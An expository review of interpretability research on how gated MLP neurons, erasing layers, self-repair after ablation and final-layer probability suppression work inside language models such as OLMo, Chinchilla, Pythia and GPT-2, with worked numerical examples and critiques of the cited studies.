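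If the rule is right, the depletion neurons with clean vocabulary readings in OLMo-7B mostly restore tokens that the stream points away from, rather than remove existing candidates. But the rule is unreliable, especially here. In 114 of the 187 neurons, the gate weights and $w_{in}$ are nearly orthogonal, so the guess depends on a weak cosine.

The researchers also examined one prediction or suppression neuron from each class, all in the last four of OLMo-7B's 32 layers. Two are the neurons for "again" and "when" from the previous section, which are depletion and proportional change neurons respectively. The other four all raise their tokens at their strongest activations, but in different circumstances:

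- The enrichment neuron raises "review" when it is already a candidate, for example on the line break after the description of an e-book.
- The conditional enrichment neuron raises "well" after "Oh".
- The conditional depletion neuron raises "these" when the stream points away from "these" but towards words such as "today" and "nowadays". The researchers connect this with the phrase "these days".
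- The orthogonal output neuron raises "there" after "here or".

The word "depletion" can be misleading, because the neuron for "these" depletes the evidence against "these". This neuron also uses two different sets of weights to check much the same thing, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. If the two sets were identical, the neuron would activate strongly for half of the possible directions of the stream. When they are at right angles, it has a strong positive activation for only a quarter of them, so it can detect a concept more precisely.

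### How a suppression neuron can raise its tokens

The neuron for "when" is the clearest case of a reversed sign. Its output weights point away from "when", so by its vocabulary reading alone it would be a suppression neuron. To calculate what it does in a given context, one needs both factors of the activation, $\sigma(w_{gate}\cdot x)$ and $w_{in}\cdot x$. In OLMo, $\sigma$ is the Swish function:

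$$\mathrm{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This is close to $t$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

Suppose each unit of activation changes the logit for "when" by −0.1. The inputs in the table are made up, but the large activations are similar in size to the real neuron's strongest one.

| $w_{gate}\cdot x$ | $w_{in}\cdot x$ | Swish of the gate input | Activation | Change in logit for "when" |
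|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | −0.57 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | +0.57 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | +0.05 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | −0.05 |

In the first two rows, the gate is open, which for this neuron means that "when" is absent from the stream. The sign of the activation then depends on $w_{in}$, which points away from words about time. If the context concerns time, $w_{in}\cdot x$ is negative, two minus signs cancel, and the neuron raises "when". Otherwise, the neuron lowers "when" further. Its strongest activation, −6.14, came on the word "at" in a garbled sentence about web pages, where the actual continuation was "as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that software had paraphrased "at once" word by word, and that the model had learned the similar error "at when".

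Reversed signs also complicate interventions. Hiraoka and Inui define a neuron's activation as the output of the activation function, which in a gated model is only the first of the two factors that multiply $w_{out}$. Adding 1 to this output adds $(w_{in}\cdot x)\,w_{out}$ to the residual stream. Because the sign of $w_{in}\cdot x$ can change with context, the same intervention can promote a token in one context and suppress it in another.

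### What closed gates do

In the last two rows of the table, the neuron's gate is closed, meaning the input to $\sigma$ is negative. Each closed neuron contributes very little, so researchers often treat it as switched off, but the contributions can add up if many closed neurons push the same way.

Suppose that an earlier layer adds a small vector $r$ to the stream. Ignoring normalisation, an ungated neuron's output changes by about

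$$\sigma'(w_{in}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot r)\,w_{out}$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function. The slope is positive for most inputs, so the neuron usually pushes against $r$ only if its input and output weights oppose each other. In a gated neuron, if $r$ leaves the gate alone, the change is

$$\sigma(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot r)\,w_{out}$$

Here the value of $\sigma$ matters instead of its slope, and that value is negative when the gate is closed. A neuron with similar $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ then subtracts a little of $r$, although the cosine alone would suggest that it adds more of $r$.

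Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured this effect in ten gated models with up to 8 billion parameters, in layers from about one eighth to five eighths of the way through. Between 62% and 83% of the gates were closed at any given token, and 53% to 91% of the neurons had $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ pointing in broadly similar directions. Averaged over all directions, a gated MLP layer reduced a vector in the residual stream by 15% to 46% of the vector's size, although it strengthened a fifth to a third of individual directions. Closed neurons with similar input and output weights accounted for most of the reduction.

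Patrawala and colleagues suggested in 2025 that when a layer writes against the previous one, it is selectively rejecting features that don't fit the context. To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared the previous layer's actual output with that layer's output at a different token. If the next layer rejected specific features, it should push harder against the actual output. Instead, in all ten models, it pushed slightly harder against the output from the other token.

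They also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. Initially, the next MLP layer pushed back against the previous layer's output by 34% of its size. This fell to about zero in the altered model and to 32% in a control model trained on the same text without the change. The altered model was worse at predicting text, with a loss of 2.89 instead of 2.72. It was still improving when training stopped, so it is unclear how much of the damage would have been permanent.

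So a gated layer can push against what it detects without singling anything out. These results are averages over directions, however, and the researchers say that ruling out selective removal of particular features would require a catalogue of individual features. They also cite a 2026 follow-up by Gerstner and others, which found that neurons with opposed input and output weights have a strong effect when their gate values are negative.

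Negative inputs to the activation function can also have quite specific uses. Kong et al. (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, disabled these inputs in a small group of neurons whose inputs are distributed very differently from a bell curve. This mainly damaged the model's handling of grammar. A control ablation that harmed general text prediction equally did more damage on tests unrelated to grammar.

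## Late MLP layers that undo earlier predictions

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict, whereas OPT's token detectors lower the logit of the token it has just read. They found these layers while investigating why removing an attention layer from their Chinchilla model often lowered the top token's logit by much less than the layer seemed to have contributed.

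### Removing layers from Chinchilla 7B

The prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt stops just before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". For each of 1,209 prompts, the researchers tracked only the centred logit of the token that had the highest logit in the intact model.

The study measured the direct and total effects of every attention and MLP layer, averaging each total effect over replacement outputs from 15 other prompts.

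For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. This is unexpected, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution to the prediction and may also deprive later layers of information they use. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why, the researchers measured the direct effect of every layer in the intact model and again after removing one layer. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit much more than before, while the effects of the other attention layers barely changed. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less.

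McGrath and colleagues named the first response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They attributed the second to erasure, in which a later component suppresses a token in proportion to how strongly earlier components promoted it.

### Two explanations for the missing loss

The paper illustrates the difference with a toy model. An input $u$ sets a component $x$ to the same value, and the output is

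$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

where $f$ stands for the later layers. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged under either of these rules:

$$f(x,u) = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

Under erasure, $y$ is zero before and after the ablation, because the later layers always cancel $x$'s contribution. Under self-repair, $y$ equals $u$ both times, because the later layers supply $u$ only when $x$ is missing.

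Real layers compensate only partly when an earlier layer is removed. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the logit of "baseball". In one model, a later MLP layer subtracts half of what that attention layer added. In another, a backup attention layer adds 2, but only if the first one is removed.

| | First attention layer | Later layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing MLP, intact | +4 | −2 | 2 |
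| Erasing MLP, attention removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup attention, intact | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Backup attention, first layer removed | 0 | +2 | 2 |

In both models, the ablation lowers the logit by 2, not 4. Telling the two models apart requires looking at what the later layer contributed before the ablation.

Most later papers call both cases "self-repair", although the term suits erasure badly because the erasing MLP doesn't repair anything. The attention layer directly adds 4 logits, but the MLP removes 2 of them, so in this case the total effect describes the layer's importance better than the direct effect.

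### How much the later layers made up

Across all prompts, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of every layer after the ablated one, and compared this sum with the direct effect lost to the ablation. When they ablated a middle layer, where compensation was strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the loss. For every ablated layer after the 13th, the later layers restored less than the full loss on average.

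The relationship was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how large. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the variance explained would be 100%.

The source of the compensation also shifted with depth. After ablations in early layers, changes in later attention layers contributed more. By layer 22, the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers suppressing the top token less. The paper attributes the 92% to the Hydra effect, but by its own breakdown, attention layers contributed very little of the response at that layer.

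An earlier study of GPT-2 small found backup attention heads and suggested that dropout was responsible, because switching off random units during training might lead a model to develop backups. DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model without dropout, and the model still shows compensation. Dropout therefore can't be necessary for compensation, though it could still contribute in models that use it.

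Tracking only the top token doesn't show how the MLP layers change the rest of the prediction. Suppose attention adds 4 to the logit of "baseball" and 3 to that of "football". If the MLP layer halves both contributions, "baseball" stays ahead but with a lower probability. If the MLP layer subtracts 2 from "baseball" alone, "football" takes the lead. The logit of "baseball" falls by 2 in both cases. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether considering more tokens would show that these layers recalibrate the prediction.

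### Erasing neurons in Pythia-160M

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at smaller parts and more varied text. They removed individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, from models of several families and ran most of them on a million tokens of the Pile. They also tracked the token that actually came next instead of the model's top prediction. Their measure is

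$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. For the attention layer in the example above, this gives −2 − (−4), or 2.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, removing a head that promoted the correct answer made that answer more likely. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relationship between direct effect and loss.

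The researchers call one source of self-repair anti-erasure. If an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the net effect is $0.3x$. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. The $0.7x$ difference is the self-repair.

The definition of erasure requires the early component to cause the later one's subtraction. If a third component drives both, removing the early component leaves the subtraction in place and there is no anti-erasure. Identifying an erasing neuron therefore requires showing that it lowers the predicted token's logit, and that it does so less when the promoting component is removed.

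To look for neurons that undo earlier predictions, Rushing and Nanda removed an attention head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They kept the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most for the removal and, for each, identified the neuron that compensated most. On most of these tokens, the neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the removal. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, often strongly, so a layer can help a prediction overall even when some of its neurons weaken it.

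The researchers chose the tokens and neurons with the largest responses, so they couldn't estimate how common this is. But the selection didn't guarantee that the neurons would start out opposing the correct token, because a neuron that went from having no effect on that token to raising it would also have qualified.

A few neurons can account for a large part of the self-repair that follows a head's removal. In Llama-7B, the most self-repairing of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens. However, Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer also change slightly, in ways that largely cancel out. Llama-7B was also an exception in that only its top-ranked neuron typically suppressed the correct token before the head was removed, so the other high-ranking neurons contributed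 to self-repair but were not erasers.

The most self-repairing neurons also differed between prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

### The part played by normalisation

Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so nothing can respond to a head in its last layer except the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda nevertheless found self-repair for such heads. If $s$ is the normalisation scale in the intact model and $s'$ the scale after the ablation, the correct token's logit changes by

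$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and ablating the head reduces the scale so that $s/s'$ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

A head that strongly promotes the right token tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing its output usually makes the stream shorter. This reduces the LayerNorm scale, which magnifies what is left. When the researchers replaced the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M with its output on other text, the scale fell on 91% of the tokens for which the head mattered most, and it fell on all of them when they set the output to zero.

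On average, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. The researchers treat this number as a rough indication, because they had to cap each token's value between 0% and 100% to keep extreme cases from dominating. (The paper also describes it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

This kind of repair is not specific to any token. A smaller scale multiplies every centred logit by the same factor, so it increases the lead of whichever token is ahead, even if that token is wrong.

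### Whether erasing neurons are suppression neurons

Rushing and Nanda call their erasing neurons "potentially related" to the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues identified from output weights. Such a link would explain why the erasing neurons vary between prompts, since a neuron that suppresses year tokens can erase a prediction only when an earlier component has promoted a year. It would also fit the finding that suppression neurons activate most often before the tokens they suppress.

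But suppression neurons are defined by the tokens whose logits they lower, while an erasing neuron is defined by its response to an earlier component and can raise or lower any set of tokens. Even a random output vector lowers the logits of about half the vocabulary, so a neuron with no coherent set of tokens could still act as an eraser on some prompts.

Pythia-410M would be a good model for comparing them, because both studies analysed its neurons. One could label the neurons in its final MLP layer by skew and kurtosis, remove heads that promote years, and test whether the effect of neurons that suppress years weakens more than that of unlabelled neurons with output weights of similar length.

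*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) comes close to such a test, though it doesn't use Gurnee and colleagues' classification. The researchers asked four models whether short factual statements were true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

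They then used the weights alone to pick other neurons and directions with words for truth or falsehood among the tokens they most raise or lower. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it along a scale $\lambda$. At 1 the core has its normal activation, at −1 it has the activation from the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at 0 it is halfway between. Over this range, the contribution $E$ of a later direction $r$ to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

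$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which the researchers call counterweights, and positive for the other 16, which they call relays. They fitted each line at three values of $\lambda$. The lines predicted the response at two values in between with a median error of 9% of the direction's range.

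Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. The straight lines count against a backup that switches on suddenly, as in the toy equation, but they don't rule out one that takes over gradually. In the "baseball" example, the erasing MLP has $\text{own} = 0$ and $\gamma = -2$, so it contributes −2 in the intact model. A gradual backup with $\text{own} = 2$ and $\gamma = -2$ has the same slope but contributes nothing in the intact model. The ablation raises both contributions by 2 logits.

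The slope therefore has to be read together with the contribution at $\lambda = 1$. The paper features one counterweight per model, and each passes this check. In Gemma, for example, a neuron in layer 38 contributed −2.1 to the correct verdict in the intact model and +3.9 after the researchers strongly reversed the core's signal. Other directions were inert in the intact model, which fits erasure less well.

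The experiment also shows that a neuron's vocabulary reading reveals little about its role. The core neuron in Llama raises "true", lowers "false", and carries the verdict. But other directions with truth words in their readings opposed the verdict or had no effect on it until the researchers intervened on the core.

In these models, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that the researchers checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures measure different things. Also, giving a neuron the value it has on a matching statement does not necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a whole head does.

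### Possible reasons for the opposition

The compensation is puzzling because nobody removes layers from a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training might occasionally break components, which would favour models that can compensate. This could explain spare attention heads, but it is less clear why it would produce MLP layers that lower a good prediction in an intact model.

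Rushing and Nanda favour a different idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream is a guess at the final answer and each layer reduces the error in that guess. A late layer would then push a token down if earlier layers had promoted it too strongly, and would push it down less if one of those layers were missing. In support, they describe a head in GPT-2 medium whose contribution falls in proportion to how much of its own output they add to its input. As evidence against the hypothesis, they mention that some basic attention heads, such as those that copy repeated sequences, don't seem to be self-repaired.

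Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, provide a more detailed account for one task. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should choose "Mary". Certain attention heads retrieve the right name and raise its logit. Later ones, called copy-suppression heads, detect that the model is about to repeat a name from the text and lower it. After damaging the retrieval heads, the researchers split the loss exactly:

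$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$H$ is the fall in the lead of "Mary" over "John", and $D$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost. $R$ is how much copy suppression weakens, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced copy suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14. The copy-suppression heads had been subtracting 0.41 logits in the intact model, so removing the retrieval heads eliminated most of their effect.

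The researchers then compared six Pythia models at the same loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all of the loss and slightly more, while the 12-billion-parameter model still had a net loss of 0.38 logits. Much of the difference came from copy suppression, which subtracted 1.1 logits in the intact small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had much less suppression to remove.

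Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens to read intermediate predictions. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it kept growing until the last layer. They suggest that late suppression corrects this overshoot and that larger models need less correction because they overshoot less. In four of the models, suppression and overshoot also developed broadly together during training. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that one caused the other, because the researchers only observed the training checkpoints.

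The suppressors in this study are attention heads, and the MLP layers appear only as part of $B$, so the study doesn't show whether erasing neurons also matter less in larger models. The comparison across model sizes includes only two copy-suppression heads per model, so it could miss suppression spread over more heads in the larger ones. This wouldn't affect the decline in total repair, which the researchers measured without classifying the heads.

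The net response can also be small even when individual responses are large. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the responses of the other attention heads added up to only 0.07 logits, but the loss grew by about 0.30 when the researchers stopped a selected group of these heads from responding.

### Selective erasure or general damping

Layers earlier in the network also write against the layers before them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer's output points partly away from the previous layer's output, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the network, so it is a different finding from the late erasure in Chinchilla.

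When Patrawala and colleagues scaled up a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more, roughly in proportion. The next layer could even write in the missing direction when they removed the output, particularly early in the network. These two responses to an intervention look alike. In OLMo 7B, the opposition was absent 5% of the way through training and had appeared by 21%, so the model learns it.

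The researchers also estimated how the next layer responds to small changes in every direction. Among the directions that contribute most to the previous layer's output, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others. The researchers took this as evidence that layers reject particular features. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan's comparison with another token's output counted against that view, and they found a similar split for that output too.

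The same doubt applies to anti-erasure. Rushing and Nanda studied a head before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M. In the same model, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that early and middle MLP layers reduced what the previous layer had written by about 36%. If the final MLP layer did this to most directions, removing a head would weaken the layer's push against the token that head promotes, even if no neuron in the layer were specialised for that token. But they didn't measure the final layer, so we can't infer from this figure what it does.

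To test whether the final MLP layer erases predictions selectively or damps all directions, one could add two vectors of equal length to the residual stream just before it, one that promotes a likely token and one in a random direction. If the layer cancelled both equally, general damping would be enough to explain the result. Cancelling much more of the likely-token vector would be evidence of selective erasure.

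### Misleading attribution

Researchers often look for the components behind a prediction by multiplying each component's output by the unembedding and ranking the results. This method, direct logit attribution, measures direct effects, so it counts a component's contribution in full even when later layers cancel it.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, demonstrate the problem in a four-layer transformer. To track how much of a component's output $b$ is still present in the residual stream $a$, they use the projection ratio:

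$$PR(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of the third layer, which reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction. When the researchers hid the first head's output from the part of the later heads that determines what they write, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The later heads were therefore responding to the first head's output. (The erasers here are attention heads, so the experiment isn't evidence about MLP neurons.)

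The researchers then looked for prompts that would make direct attribution misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to direct attribution, the first-layer head pushes the prediction substantially towards "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attribution hardly changed. The head pushed towards "bottom" regardless of the text, and later heads removed most of that push. For the four other heads with the highest attribution, the replacement had a large effect, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

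The attributions still add up correctly if the erasing heads are included, but interpreting one term of the sum in isolation is a mistake. In the "baseball" example, a ranking would list the attention layer at +4 and the erasing MLP at −2, as though the attention layer helped and the MLP did unrelated harm. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing many prompts with different correct answers and combining attribution with interventions.

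Ablation has the opposite weakness, because a backup can make an important component look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore measures the effect of ablating each component twice, once with a chosen set of other components in place and once with that set removed. Ablating a dormant backup has little effect until the set is removed, when the effect becomes large.

In the "baseball" example, ablating the backup attention layer has no effect while the first attention layer is intact, but lowers the logit by 2 once the first layer is ablated. Ablating the erasing MLP raises the logit by 2 while the first attention layer is intact and has no effect once that layer is ablated. Both effects fall by 2 logits when the first layer is ablated, so this change alone can't distinguish a backup from an eraser. The effect measured with the first layer intact can, because it is zero for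 the backup and positive for the eraser.

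## Why the final layer lowers the probability of correct answers

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, report that the final layer lowers the probability of the correct answer. After a prompt such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", the probability of "Paris" rises in the later layers and then drops in the last one. They call this a "universal anti-overconfidence mechanism", because training heavily penalizes a model for being confident and wrong. The drop appears in every model they tested, but there is much less evidence that its purpose is to prevent overconfidence. It may also have a different cause from the erasure in Chinchilla.

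### A fall that rankings hide

Lv and colleagues combined 15 sentence templates with 15 countries to make 225 prompts. They used GPT-2 small, medium and large, OPT-1.3B, Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They also tested a second task, in which the model names the developer of a product (Apple for the iPhone, for example). The most detailed results are for capitals in GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers they number from 0 to 11.

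The logit lens shows the model's prediction after each layer. In GPT-2 small, the name of the country becomes likely in layer 9, and the capital becomes more likely than the country in layer 10. Layer 11 then lowers the probability of both.

Merullo and colleagues studied similar questions in 2023 and reported that the answer keeps its rank through the last layers, but rank can hide a large fall in probability. If "Paris" drops from 40% to 10%, it still ranks first as long as no other token has more than 10%. Merullo and colleagues also included one worked example in their prompts, so Lv and colleagues tested prompts with zero, one and two examples. The probability fell each time, but by less when the prompt contained examples.

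### Heads that attend to the first token

Two attention heads in GPT-2 small's last two layers clearly work against the correct prediction, but blocking them hardly changed the capital's probability. They mainly lower the probability of the country's name. Blocking any single head didn't remove the fall in the capital's probability either, which suggested that many heads contribute to it.

Most heads in the last layer attend mainly to the first token of the prompt. Researchers often take this as a sign that a head is idle, since its attention must add up to 100% and so has to go somewhere. But an idle head still writes to the residual stream. Lv and colleagues found that some of these heads write common tokens such as "the", "and" and the full stop, while others write single letters or unrelated word fragments. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the first position contains no information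 about the rest of the prompt. A head that attends only to that position therefore adds much the same vector whichever country the prompt names.

To test whether this dilutes the answer, the researchers forced the heads to attend only to the final position. The capital's probability after the last attention layer rose from 13.41% to 31.68%. So the last layer's attention lowers the answer's probability, but this restriction also makes each head write something new from the final position. A cleaner test would delete only what the heads copy from the first position.

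This part of the mechanism isn't universal. In Llama-2-7B, only one head in the last layer attends mostly to the first token, and the layer's attention as a whole raises the probability of the correct answer. The final MLP layer still lowers it.

### Isolating what the final MLP layer always adds

For the MLP layer, Lv and colleagues used a linear regression. They approximated the layer's output $m$ on each prompt as

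$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h\, a_h + w_r\, r$$

where $a_h$ is the output of attention head $h$ in the same layer and $r$ is the residual stream entering the layer. The weights $w$ are single numbers, and $b$ is a vector. Both are the same for all prompts. A negative weight means that the MLP layer partly cancels a head's output, and a positive one means that it reinforces it. In the last layer, most of the head weights are positive, up to 1.55, and the weight on the incoming stream is only 0.01. By this measure, the final MLP layer mostly adds to what the heads have written instead of erasing it.

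The vector $b$ contains what the weighted terms leave out. At the best fit,

$$b = \bar m - \sum_h w_h\, \bar a_h - w_r\, \bar r$$

where the bars are averages over the prompts. So $b$ is the layer's average output on these prompts, adjusted for the average inputs. All the prompts end in "is" and lead up to the name of a capital, so $b$ may include things that the layer writes only in such sentences. We can't assume that it would write the same vector in a recipe or a computer program.

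The researchers compared $b$ with an "average token", the average of all unembedding rows weighted by each token's frequency in a large collection of web text. Adding this vector to the stream should generally favour common tokens. (Some single neurons in the final layer also shift predictions towards common tokens.) In GPT-2 small, $b$ and the average token have a cosine similarity of 0.933. With templates of the form "France's capital is", the similarity is 0.89.

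For GPT-2 medium and large, the paper reports a different measure: the cosine between the projection of $b$ onto the plane containing the average token and the correct answer's unembedding row, and the direction from the answer to the average token. The cosine was 0.976 in GPT-2 medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 large. In GPT-2 small, it was "relatively small".

These cosines are weaker evidence than they look. In a two-dimensional plane, a random direction would reach 0.661 about 27% of the time and 0.976 about 7% of the time. A cosine of 0.933 in GPT-2 small's full 768 dimensions is practically impossible by chance. But if all the unembedding rows share a large common component, $b$ could resemble their average mostly because of that component, which affects all logits in much the same way. Centring the rows first would show how much of the resemblance remains.

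The fit may also be looser than it appears. The paper reports an error of 1.65% for the last layer, which is the root mean squared error divided by the length of $m$. If the mean is taken over the 768 coordinates, as is usual, the length of the error vector is about 28 times that size, or nearly half the length of $m$. Still, replacing the MLP outputs with the fitted ones changed the capital's average logit by only 0.07, so on average the regression captures the part of the output that affects the answer.

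Lv and colleagues call the hypothesis about the average token "anecdotal" because they could test it only on GPT-2, the one model for which they had word frequencies. For OPT and Llama-2, they showed that subtracting the fitted constant reduces the fall in the correct answer's probability, but they did not show that the constant points towards common tokens.

### What the interventions changed

In the paper's main text, the capital's probability in GPT-2 small rises from 5.53% to 25.93%, but in the appendix, subtracting $b$ raises it from 15.51% to the same 25.93%. The figures are consistent if the appendix's starting point is a model whose attention heads are already masked.

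| Change to the last layer | Capital's probability after attention | Capital's probability after the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41% | 5.53% |
| Heads masked | 31.68% | 15.51% |
| Heads masked and $b$ subtracted | 31.68% | 25.93% |

Each step adds about ten percentage points to the final probability, but the first, from 5.53% to 15.51%, takes a larger change in logits than the second, from 15.51% to 25.93%. If we treat the averages as though they came from one prompt, the mask adds about 1.1 to the capital's log-odds and subtracting $b$ adds about 0.6. Crediting the MLP layer with the whole rise from 5.53% would greatly overstate its role.

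The interventions show that the last layer lowers the probability of the correct answer in these prompts, but not why it does so. Removing a shift towards common tokens would raise the capital's probability whatever the reason for the shift.

### The loss argument

The case for an anti-overconfidence function comes from the training loss. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, is right with frequency $q$ and gives its choice a probability of $p$. Its expected loss is

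$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The table shows the loss for two values of $q$.

| | Probability of 60% | Probability of 80% | Probability of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Right 99% of the time | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

If a model is right 80% of the time, its average loss is almost twice as high when it assigns its answer a probability of 99% instead of 80%. Most of that loss comes from the one case in five where the model is wrong, when the loss is 4.6. A layer that lowered the probability from 99% to 80% would therefore be very useful.

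But the second row shows that the same layer would be harmful if the model were right 99% of the time. The loss is lowest when $p$ equals $q$, so training penalises too little confidence as well as too much. Anyone who explains the fall as a guard against overconfidence therefore has to show that the prediction was too confident before the last layer.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) treats the link between loss and calibration more formally. If a simple adjustment to a model's probabilities would reduce its loss, training should already have made that adjustment. The paper therefore predicts that base models, which have only learned to predict text, will be well calibrated on questions whose answers they can anticipate. Its experiments support this prediction, and they also show that instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning tend to break calibration.

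This theory concerns the model's final output, since the loss doesn't depend directly on what the logit lens shows after earlier layers. A model that raises an answer's logit by 5 and then lowers it by 2 has the same loss as one that raises it by 3. The theory can explain why the final probability is about right, but not why earlier layers overshoot.

### Knowing the fact and predicting the next word

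Another, simpler explanation for the low probability of "Paris" is that the sentence might continue with "not", "a" or "one of the most visited cities in Europe". Lv and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 small favours "not" when the prompt has no examples. With "France's capital is", it favours "located".

Suppose only 30% of such sentences in ordinary text continue with the name of the city. A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 90% would have the correct capital but overestimate how often its name comes next. Lowering the probability to 30% would correct this error without implying any doubt that Paris is the capital.

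This would also explain why the fall is smaller when the prompt contains examples, because they make it clear that a name should come next. It would also explain why Llama-2-7B gives the correct capital an average probability of 29.11%, compared with 76.60% for the chat version. People who ask a chatbot for a capital usually want its name, so the chat model may just have learned that other continuations are rare. Lv and colleagues instead suggest that training on human preferences weakened the anti-overconfidence mechanism.

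Dividing the right capital's probability by the total for all capitals would separate the two kinds of confidence. If "Paris" has 5.5% and all other capitals together have 0.5%, "Paris" gets 92% of the probability that goes to capitals, which suggests the model is confident about which capital is right. The paper doesn't report this ratio.

It doesn't measure calibration on ordinary text either, which would be the most direct test. This would involve subtracting $b$ while the model reads varied text and checking whether the loss rises and the model becomes overconfident. A pull towards common tokens could lower the loss by adding information about how often each word occurs, even if the pull didn't depend on the model's confidence.

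Other late layers lower the probability of answers for reasons unrelated to confidence. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the final MLP layer lowers the probability of the correct character count, which makes the prediction worse. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, attention in the final layers suppresses answers the model has already listed, and the MLP layers amplify this effect. This resembles the sequence in GPT-2 small, but it serves to avoid repetition.

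### Calibration from layer to layer

*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It measured calibration after every layer on multiple-choice questions, mostly from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects and four options per question. The model answers with a single letter, which largely removes the problem of other valid continuations.

Their main measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

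$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. If a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right, its ECE is 0.25.

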